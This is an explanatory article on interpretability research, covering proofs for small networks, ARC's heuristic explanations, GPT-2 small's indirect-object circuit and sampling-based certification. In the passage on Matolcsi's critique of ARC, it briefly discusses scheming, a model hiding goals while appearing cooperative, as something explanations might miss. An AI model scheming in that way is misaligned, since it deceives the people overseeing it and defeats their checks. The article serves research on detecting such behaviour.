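*Modular addition without black-boxes* first sets aside a part of the expression that is easy to handle exactly. The slope of the remaining curve is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle, the curve differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum differences gives a bound that doesn't depend on a, b or c, so a single calculation covers every input. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

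For the four key frequencies of the main network, the bounds were between 48 and 70 percent of the average size of the integral. The actual errors, found by running every input, were between 3 and 5 percent. The bounds are more than ten times too large because the rectangles are too dense in some places and too sparse in others. These errors partly cancel, but the researchers had no way to account for that without much more computation. The bounds also cover only the MLP's error, so they don't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

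The same investigation corrected the Pizza account of these networks. The Pizza formula explained 86 percent of the variance in the full logits, but the Clock formula explained 98 percent, even though the networks had constant attention. The difference came from a weaker second frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. This second frequency helps the right answer most when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, where the Pizza's signal is weakest. An explanation that kept only the main frequency would have missed this effect.

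### Composing permutations

The 120 ways to reorder five objects form a group called S5, in which doing any two reorderings in a row gives the same result as one of the 120. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to give that result for any of the 14,400 pairs. Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two different ways. Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed and used it to propose a third, which accounts for the observations behind the other two.

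The proof starts by building an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that the right answer beats the runner-up by the same margin on every pair, so one run measures the margin. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than that bound.

The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks. For about half of them it guaranteed nothing, although brute force showed that they were right on every pair. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds. Anyone who only wanted to certify these networks would still do better to run all the pairs, because that gives the exact accuracy for little extra time.

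The proof was more useful as a test of the explanation. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found many networks that departed from their account, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it requires. The guarantee averaged 91.7 percent across the 55 networks without these departures. One of the earlier explanations gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Its supporters had relied on experiments that intervened on the network's parts, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same experiments on a network for which that explanation could not be true.

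A good bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation. A bad bound is weaker evidence against one, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves many choices, and the researchers may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

### Can proofs scale?

Gross told Filan that unexplained noise is the main difficulty in proving claims about larger models, but that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle. Training a network further might make the noise small enough to bound. That would not work for activity that is noise in one circuit but important in another, so researchers would also need to rearrange such activity systematically.

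Gross also described a project to build proofs from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all of a model's layers at once. The proof first calculates the accuracy the model would have if the crosscoder described it perfectly, then bounds how far the model departs from that description. To avoid doing this separately for every input, it checks how each pair of features interacts. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the number of features, and a crosscoder with a million features would need on the order of a trillion runs of the network. Even a perfect result would cover only a particular dataset, which the researchers must first encode in full.

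The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term. It argues that a proof must account for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those unrelated to the behavior in question. To get a tight bound, the proof must show that these interactions contain no harmful structure, and the absence of structure is notoriously hard to prove. For example, about a tenth of the known digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved that this continues, even though nobody doubts it.

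### Heuristic explanations

ARC proposes assuming there is no structure until someone points some out. A heuristic explanation takes the structure researchers have found, treats everything else as random, and gives a best estimate. For the digits of π, the estimate is that one in ten is a zero. New evidence can overturn such an estimate, but not a proof. ARC hopes to make the estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure.

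Interpretability researchers already rely on the premise that no other part of the network interferes. When they find weights connecting one curve-detecting neuron to another in an image model, they conclude that the first helps to activate the second. To prove this, they would need to rule out a third neuron that cancels the effect, but they usually assume that there isn't one.

ARC tested the idea on the same task of finding the largest number. Its explanation roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees.

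To compare explanations, ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output counts as one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. This explanation takes 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits of surprise, for a total of 107.25. It is a better explanation, but it isn't a proof, because an OR gate can output FALSE.

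The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. An explanation that describes this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise, because "A or not A" is always true. The best explanation of this circuit is therefore also a proof. If no such pattern exists, for example because a network has memorized a list of facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation.

The main objection to a heuristic explanation is that it can correctly estimate a network's accuracy at 0.999 without guaranteeing the answer on a single input. The default assumption of randomness can also be wrong. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers in their four matrices with random numbers of similar sizes, the largest effect on the scores averaged 1.31. The real value was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the apparent noise had some structure. They suspect that training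 tolerated larger errors among large numbers, which tend to be further from their nearest competitor. The difference was harmless in that network, but treating the leftovers as random would have meant underestimating their largest effect.

David Matolcsi raised a related problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation has limited capacity, and most of it will go to whatever matters for the model's performance. Scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, might have no effect on performance during training. Matolcsi did not see how the method could reliably explain scheming without also spending capacity on countless other things equally irrelevant to performance. A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, but was not sure that critics would find them more comforting.

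Gross thinks researchers could compromise by proving what they can about the structured parts of a network and using sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest. When he spoke to Filan, he had not yet tested how tight the resulting bounds would be.

### Competing with sampling

Much of ARC's recent work follows from a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about research at ARC, presents it as the claim that if researchers can estimate something by running a network on random inputs, they should be able to estimate it at least as well with an algorithm that uses the network's structure. ARC says the principle turned a broad philosophical aim into a series of concrete technical problems.

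According to *Competing with sampling*, 4o4 AI's summary of an ARC progress report, the explanations in this program can be as large and as hard for people to understand as the model itself, provided an algorithm can use them to estimate the model's behavior. The summary also reports progress toward matching sampling on MLPs with random weights and on trained two-layer MLPs. ARC has since developed fairly general methods for a wider class of estimation problems and launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random MLPs.

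These networks are much simpler than a language model, and random weights are the easiest case for a method that assumes randomness by default. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the plan to find mechanistic explanations and use them to detect misalignment "an ambitious bet". Even if the plan succeeds, algorithms that match sampling would estimate averages. They would help with rare failures only if they could also estimate probabilities too small for sampling to detect, and a low estimate would still not prove that no input causes a failure.

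## The indirect-object circuit and how its domain enters the explanation

The networks in the previous two sections each learned a single task, on inputs that researchers could describe completely. GPT-2 learned to predict the next token of ordinary web text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied one ability that its smallest version, GPT-2 small, gained from this training. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary", the indirect object, than to "John", the subject. They call this task indirect object identification and explain it with a circuit of 26 attention heads.

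Researchers still use the circuit as a test case. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it to test a theory about ablation because its heads already have published roles. The circuit is so well known that AI models have memorized it. When Haklay, Prakash and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), the model recited most of the heads and their roles without running any experiments.

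### What GPT-2 small does on the task

Wang and colleagues tested the model on 100,000 generated sentences. The right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

However, the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent. The rest went to other tokens, so the model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still write something else. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran a small test that required the right name to be the first word the model wrote. GPT-2 small succeeded on 79.7 percent of 300 similar prompts, and it failed on 42 of the 45 in which someone gave "the keys". Any other word counted as a failure, so these results don't contradict the 99.3 percent. The circuit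 explains how the model chooses between two names, which isn't enough on its own to predict what the model will write.

### The algorithm and the heads

Wang and colleagues describe the model's method as a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The 26 heads carry out these steps. They fall into seven classes, and each class acts at a particular position in the sentence:

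| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
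| Name-mover | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Final "to" | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

Information about John reaches the second "John" by two routes. In one, the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". In the other, the previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", which lets the induction heads match the second "John" to "went". Induction heads normally continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the logit of B the next time A appears. In this circuit their output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

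The S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) then move this information to the end of the sentence. From the final "to", they give the second "John" about 51 percent of their attention on average. Their output changes the name-mover heads' queries, which are the vectors that determine which positions those heads attend to, so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary", with 59 percent of their attention on average, and copy that name into the output.

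The researchers found these connections by working backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sent along one path with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped sharply, the path had carried something the prediction depended on. They also checked that the name movers copy names in general. They calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

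The S-inhibition heads turn out to send two signals. One identifies the name to avoid, and the other identifies the position to avoid, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the heads' output with their output on altered sentences, in which one signal or both pointed to the wrong person. The results roughly follow a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal t takes the same values, or 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. The formula gives −1.32 when only the position signal is reversed. The measured value was −0.99, so the model favored "John" even though the name signal still counted against that name.

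Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads began to do the same job. They suspect that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Because of backup heads, removing one head at a time can make an important head look dispensable.

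### Fifteen templates

All of these measurements come from one task distribution. It has 15 sentence templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and each has two versions, one for each order of the names. A program fills in names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from short handmade lists. With 20 places and 20 objects, the templates can produce about 103 million sentences.

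Every name, place and object is a single token. This keeps the words of a template at the same positions in every sentence, which the researchers needed to average a head's output position by position. The experiments therefore never included a name that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, although a user could easily type one. Every template introduces exactly two people, joins their names with "and", repeats one of the names, and ends with "to".

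Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the position signal was, but expected it to depend mostly on the distance between the two appearances of "John". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that it depends instead on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". The paper tested this by taking the two attention layers that contain the main induction heads and replacing their output at the second "John" with their output on altered sentences. When the altered sentences had different names and extra text at the beginning and between the two appearances of the repeated name, but left the name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93 percent of its logit difference. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43 percent.

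Every template contains "and", so within the templates a signal for "the name before *and*" can't be distinguished from a signal for "the first name in the sentence". An explanation using either description would fit all 103 million sentences equally well. Their predictions differ only on sentences outside the domain, such as the ones with "alongside".

The order of the names also matters. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used the same kinds of templates but traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model got right. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names, and the rest of the wording made no clear difference. One name mover received very different signals in the two clusters. When the right name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball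 to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, that feature couldn't pick it out, and the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the clusters don't depend on them. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders, so the clusters suggest that the published circuit combines two somewhat different mechanisms.

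### What mean ablation leaves in place

The domain also affects the explanation through the ablation. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over reference sentences, which used the same templates but had three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". They averaged each template separately, so anything that stays the same across a template's reference sentences remains in the network, even if the head that supplies it is outside the circuit.

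Grammar is the main example. In every reference sentence for a given template, the verb is in the same place and a person's name makes sense as the next word. If heads outside the circuit supply that information, the ablated network still receives it, so the circuit can score well without any mechanism for detecting that a name should come next.

The researchers did this because zero ablation gave noisy results and because they wanted to isolate the choice between names from general grammar. In an earlier version of the work, they took the averages over ordinary two-name sentences. Those sentences all repeat one name, so the averages still contained the information that a name was repeated. Ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads therefore had little effect, even though they are two of the most important classes of heads.

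Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that a task can't be separated from the ablation used to study it. They argue that researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if they want to take it as given that the model will output a name. They also found that the circuit's score was sensitive to details of the method. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and they rose with the number of reference sentences used for the averages.

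A larger gap is that the explanation doesn't cover what the MLP layers contribute. Wang and colleagues left them running normally in their main experiments, because only attention heads move information between positions. Knocking out any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together reduced the logit difference from about 3.6 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The MLPs are therefore necessary for the task.

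### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference after ablating everything outside circuit C, and let M be the full model. C \ K means the circuit without a set of heads K.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13 percent of the full model's 3.56, which is why people often say the circuit recovers 87 percent of the model's performance. This calculation does not subtract a baseline, unlike the formula in the first section.

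A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose a model has two mechanisms that each produce the right answer. A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but we would wrongly predict from it that the model fails without that mechanism. The completeness criterion is meant to detect such omissions. It requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so that the circuit and the model perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both.

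Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then searched for larger gaps by building K one head at a time, choosing heads that made a large difference. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference of the intact model, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not identify what the circuit was missing.

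Minimality requires that for each head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads such that removing v in addition to K noticeably changes the circuit's performance. The circuit passed, but the required change was only 1 percent of the original logit difference. Two of the backup heads changed the logit difference by only 0.04.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, which is better than the full circuit's 0.46, but it was less complete. The researchers easily showed that it was incomplete by removing random sets or whole classes of heads.

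Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It feeds a different sentence into every path that is irrelevant under the explanation, so that only the proposed paths carry information about the original sentence. When the test preserved only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, the model kept about 22 percent of its logit difference on average, though this varied greatly between sentences. When a more lenient version also preserved the paths through the MLPs, the model kept about half of the logit difference. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behavior, but that many more paths matter and have no short description.

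All of these tests average over sentences from the templates. The completeness test looks for the worst-case set of heads, but not the worst-case sentence. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness varies widely between prompts.

### Sentences designed to fool the model

If the model finds the right name by eliminating the repeated one, repeating both names should cause it to make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in the middle. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and one in which John gives away a bottle of milk. As a control, they added the same sentences with John's name instead of Mary's.

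| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the longer text was not the problem. The explanation had predicted a weakness on inputs outside its domain, which is better evidence of understanding than another good score on the templates.

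The researchers pointed out that the sentences are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. They also did not fully understand why the sentences work. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John". Their analysis did not cover this pattern because it occurs in neither the original sentences nor the reference sentences.

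The three-step algorithm doesn't cover these sentences either, because taken literally it removes both names and leaves nothing to output. The model still preferred the right name on 76.6 percent of them, so it must use something that the algorithm leaves out. The circuit was useful for finding inputs where the model might have trouble, but it could not predict what the model would do on them.

### A sample from an open language

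The definition of addition modulo 113 specifies every possible input, so researchers could run them all. No similar rule produces every English sentence with an indirect object, so nobody can list them all. Researchers chose the 15 templates as a sample, partly for convenience, and they can't extend a good result on those templates to such sentences in general by running the remaining cases.

Even within the templates, the published result is an average over 100,000 sentences, about a tenth of a percent of those the templates can produce. If the 0.7 percent error rate holds for the rest, the model prefers the wrong name on roughly 720,000 of them, and the average doesn't show which ones.

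GPT-2 also differs from the modular addition network in that it performs many other tasks. The circuit uses 26 of its 144 heads, and those heads are active on other kinds of text too. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* examined the features associated with every head in GPT-2 small and found only 14 heads that seemed to perform a single task. One head is called a backup name mover because of what it does on the templates, but it also helps to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8... Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. In both of these other tasks, ablating it did more damage than ablating any other head in its layer.

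A head's label can also be wrong about ordinary text. Pythia-160M, another small language model, has its own circuit for the same task. Haklay and colleagues checked a head in this model that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head. On 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time.

Other labels fit better outside the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens, repeated in the same order. Of all the model's heads, the circuit's two previous-token heads attended most consistently to the previous token, and two of its induction heads were among the five that best fitted the induction pattern. Two of its three duplicate-token heads were among the top three at attending to earlier copies of a token. The third did not stand out on random tokens. In web text, it mostly attended to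 the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it attended to the earlier occurrence.

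## Rare failures inside the tested distribution, and what sampling can certify

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared the indirect-object circuit's output with GPT-2 small's on a million pairs of prompts to find out how badly the circuit can do on single sentences from its own task. They did the same for two other published circuits. One is GPT-2 small's circuit for the greater-than task, in which a prompt like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" calls for a two-digit number above 94. The other, from a four-layer transformer that documents Python functions, predicts the name of the next argument to describe.

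Each pair consisted of a task prompt and a replacement prompt, which supplied the outputs for resample ablation. The researchers drew 1,000 prompts of each kind and tried every combination.

They measured disagreement with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

KL = Σ M(t) ln(M(t) / C(t)), summed over all tokens t

Here M(t) is the probability that the full model gives token t, and C(t) is the probability that the circuit gives it. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly and has no upper limit. The indirect-object circuit's average divergence is 5.15, and its maximum is 14.64. If the model were certain of "Mary", a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of 1 in 172, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean 1 in 2.3 million.

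The maximum came from the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model strongly favored "Tiffany". The circuit's top three tokens were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name that appears only in the replacement prompt.

### The choice of replacement prompts

These results depend heavily on how the researchers paired the prompts. In the original dataset, a replacement prompt for the indirect-object task has the same place and object as the prompt it goes with, and only the names differ. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the place and object differ too. They argued that this is fair because nothing in the published explanation depends on places or objects. They also reported results with the original pairing:

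| Circuit | Replacement prompts | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python documentation | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

An average of 5.15 is so high that the circuit does poorly on most of the unmatched pairs, not just rare ones. This may partly overstate the circuit's failure, since the divergence covers the whole vocabulary and Wang and colleagues only set out to explain the choice between two names. The matched pairs better show that a good average can hide bad cases, because their maximum divergence is 15 times the mean. In all ten of the worst matched pairs that the researchers list, the model chose the right name and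 the circuit chose the repeated one.

Many of the worst prompts involve romantic objects. Three of the dataset's eight objects could count as romantic (a ring, a kiss and a necklace), and they appear in eight of the ten worst matched pairs. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active when the object is romantic, but they did not identify any such parts. The evidence is also mixed, because all ten of those pairs use the same template, and a basketball appears in four of the ten worst unmatched pairs, including the worst one.

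The greater-than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst unmatched pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. Those pairs combined a late starting year, such as 1694, with a replacement prompt whose year ended in 01. Few two-digit numbers are above 94 and almost all are above 01, so anyone who understood the task could have predicted that these pairs would be hardest.

Eight objects are a small sample of the things people give each other, and GPT-2 small's accuracy can depend on a single object. In the small test by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, prompts with "the keys" accounted for most of the model's failures, and it failed on only 7.5 percent of the other prompts. The effect was easy to notice because "the keys" appeared in 15 percent of the prompts. If the phrase had appeared in one prompt in a thousand, it would have lowered average accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

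### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A good explanation of a model should also predict its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect-object prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. They then checked how often circuits made the same choice as the model, separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong.

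With mean ablation, the published 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It matched the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those the model got wrong, because the circuit gave the right answer on most of them. Choosing between the two names at random would match about half of the model's errors.

This barely affects the overall average. The circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8 percent of all prompts, and would still have agreed on 98.6 percent if it had reproduced none of the errors.

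Circuits from three automated methods had the same weakness, although those methods are designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes. Each of the four circuits matched between 97.3 and 99.5 percent of the model's correct answers, but between 11.4 and 41.7 percent of its errors. The circuit that matched the most errors had 6,498 edges, about 16 times as many as one of the others.

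Circuits can match a model's errors less often than its correct answers even when errors are common enough to influence the search for a circuit. Zhang and colleagues also studied Gemma-2, a small language model from Google, on multiple-choice science questions, where 38.4 percent of the examples used for the search were errors. A circuit with 1 percent of the model's edges matched 80.3 percent of its correct answers and 54.4 percent of its errors. The gap may instead arise because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. Comparing errors with equally close correct answers narrowed several of the gaps on science questions, but a gap remained for every indirect-object circuit.

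Adding 63 outputs of attention heads at particular positions, found by searching for ones that would recover the errors, supplied some of what the 26-head circuit was missing. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement barely improved. Random additions with the same structure never raised agreement on errors above 41.3 percent.

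Some of the added heads carry information about the object. When the researchers replaced that information with the equivalent for "snack", the circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. For 68 of these, the switch depended on a change in the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the model away from the repeated name. So the object affects which name the circuit predicts on some prompts, although it has no role in the three-step algorithm. This fits the earlier finding about kisses and necklaces but doesn't show that the same heads are responsible.

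### When the score favors the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the circuit with the higher score better reproduces the model's answers. They compared circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would have an unfair advantage. They based the faithfulness score on KL divergence over 100 prompts, then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. On the greater-than task, they instead accepted any valid answer.

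In tests of four automated discovery methods on four language-model tasks, including the indirect-object task, the circuit rated more faithful under resample ablation gave the worse answers in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, it was worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. With only 100 test prompts, some differences of that size are probably chance.

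Results were worse with other kinds of ablation. The researchers made more circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones. On the greater-than task with zero ablation, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness was the worse one in 53.4 percent of pairs, about the rate expected from choosing at random. The average loss in those pairs was 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the ablation. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces those signals with unfamiliar ones. A circuit can therefore score well because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they took 100 reversals that had held up on new prompts and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness.

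This is good evidence that replaced signals contribute to the problem, though the test was lenient. The researchers tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each case, and the largest sets restored 80 percent of the available groups of connections. The 60 cases in which restoring about 5 percent was enough are more convincing. The measure of which circuit is better also relies on resample ablation, so it is subject to the same distortion.

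### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a researcher draws n prompts at random from a task distribution and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996. The table also gives the chance that n tests completely miss a type of input with a frequency of one in a million:

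| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million type |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 36.8% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

If a circuit matched the model perfectly on 100,000 of the 103 million indirect-object sentences, the bound on its failure rate would be 0.003 percent, which still allows about 3,100 failures across the full set.

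The formula requires independent tests. The million pairs in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's main experiment are not independent, because they come from only 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacements. If none of the 1,000 prompts mentions a kiss, adding more replacements won't reveal a problem with kisses. The researchers suggest treating the sample as 1,000 independent tests, though they consider that number an underestimate.

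They also calculated how many tests are needed to bound a percentile of the divergence. With 1,049 independent tests, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile, with 95 percent confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 percent confidence and a tighter margin takes 31,236 tests. Either way, the bound doesn't cover a small fraction of inputs, which could include the one with the largest divergence.

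Any such bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. If no prompt is more than 100 times as common in actual use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most 100 times the bound. For 10,000 tests, that raises the bound from 0.03 percent to 3 percent. There is no bound for prompts that the test could never have produced. An attacker can choose a failing prompt every time, however rare it was in the test.

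### Certifying an average

Sampling is much better at establishing averages. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how to attach a guarantee to a circuit's average score. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance, but researchers often look at results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so stopping early doesn't invalidate them.

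For the indirect-object task, Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on an altered prompt and restored some heads to their outputs on the original prompt. The score is the fraction of the logit difference that restoring these heads recovers, clipped to between 0 and 1. For a set of 13 heads, 102 samples were enough to certify an average score of at least 0.90, and 357 were enough for 0.95. The set that needed the most samples took 1,545 to reach 0.95. All of these guarantees hold with 95 percent confidence.

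Like any average, this score can hide complete failures on some prompts. Because of the cutoff at 0, a prompt counts the same whether the restored heads do nothing or make the model favor the wrong name even more.

The guarantee also depends on which interventions are tested. In a separate experiment on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee tested a simplified version that kept half of one layer's units. The tests swapped activations between two images and checked whether the two networks still agreed. They agreed 99.0 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but 68.9 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Asiaee notes that a certificate establishes the value of a chosen measure, not whether that measure captures the real mechanism.

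### The price of a circuit claim

How many experiments does a claim about a mechanism need? He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, give a general answer. They define a certificate as a rule for when to stop experimenting and assert a claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false. For a certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually, the average number of experiments is at least

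log(1/α) / D*

D* measures how well experiments can distinguish the actual mechanism from its rivals, the mechanisms that would make the claim false. The average evidence an experiment gives against a rival is the KL divergence between the distributions of results that the actual mechanism and the rival would produce. D* is this average for the rival that is hardest to rule out, under the best possible mix of experiments. If D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough to establish the claim. This happens, for example, when two networks compute the same function in different ways and the researcher can only observe inputs and outputs.

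Their experiments on circuits use two prompts that differ only in which name they repeat, so the right answers are opposite. They run the model on one prompt but replace the last-token outputs of a set of attention heads with those heads' outputs from the other prompt. The experiment succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. A set "suffices" if its success rate μ is above a threshold τ, such as 0.9. Since the rest of the model runs normally, a high success rate shows that the heads carry the information that decides the answer, but not that they could do the task alone. In GPT-2 small, three of the four S-inhibition heads suffice at a threshold of 0.9.

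For a single set of heads, the distance is

D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With a threshold of τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, a set with a success rate of 0.97 needs at least 82 experiments on average. A rate of 0.91 needs about 5,200, and a rate of 0.901 needs about 540,000. When the gap between the success rate and the threshold is small, making it ten times smaller multiplies the number of experiments needed by about a hundred.

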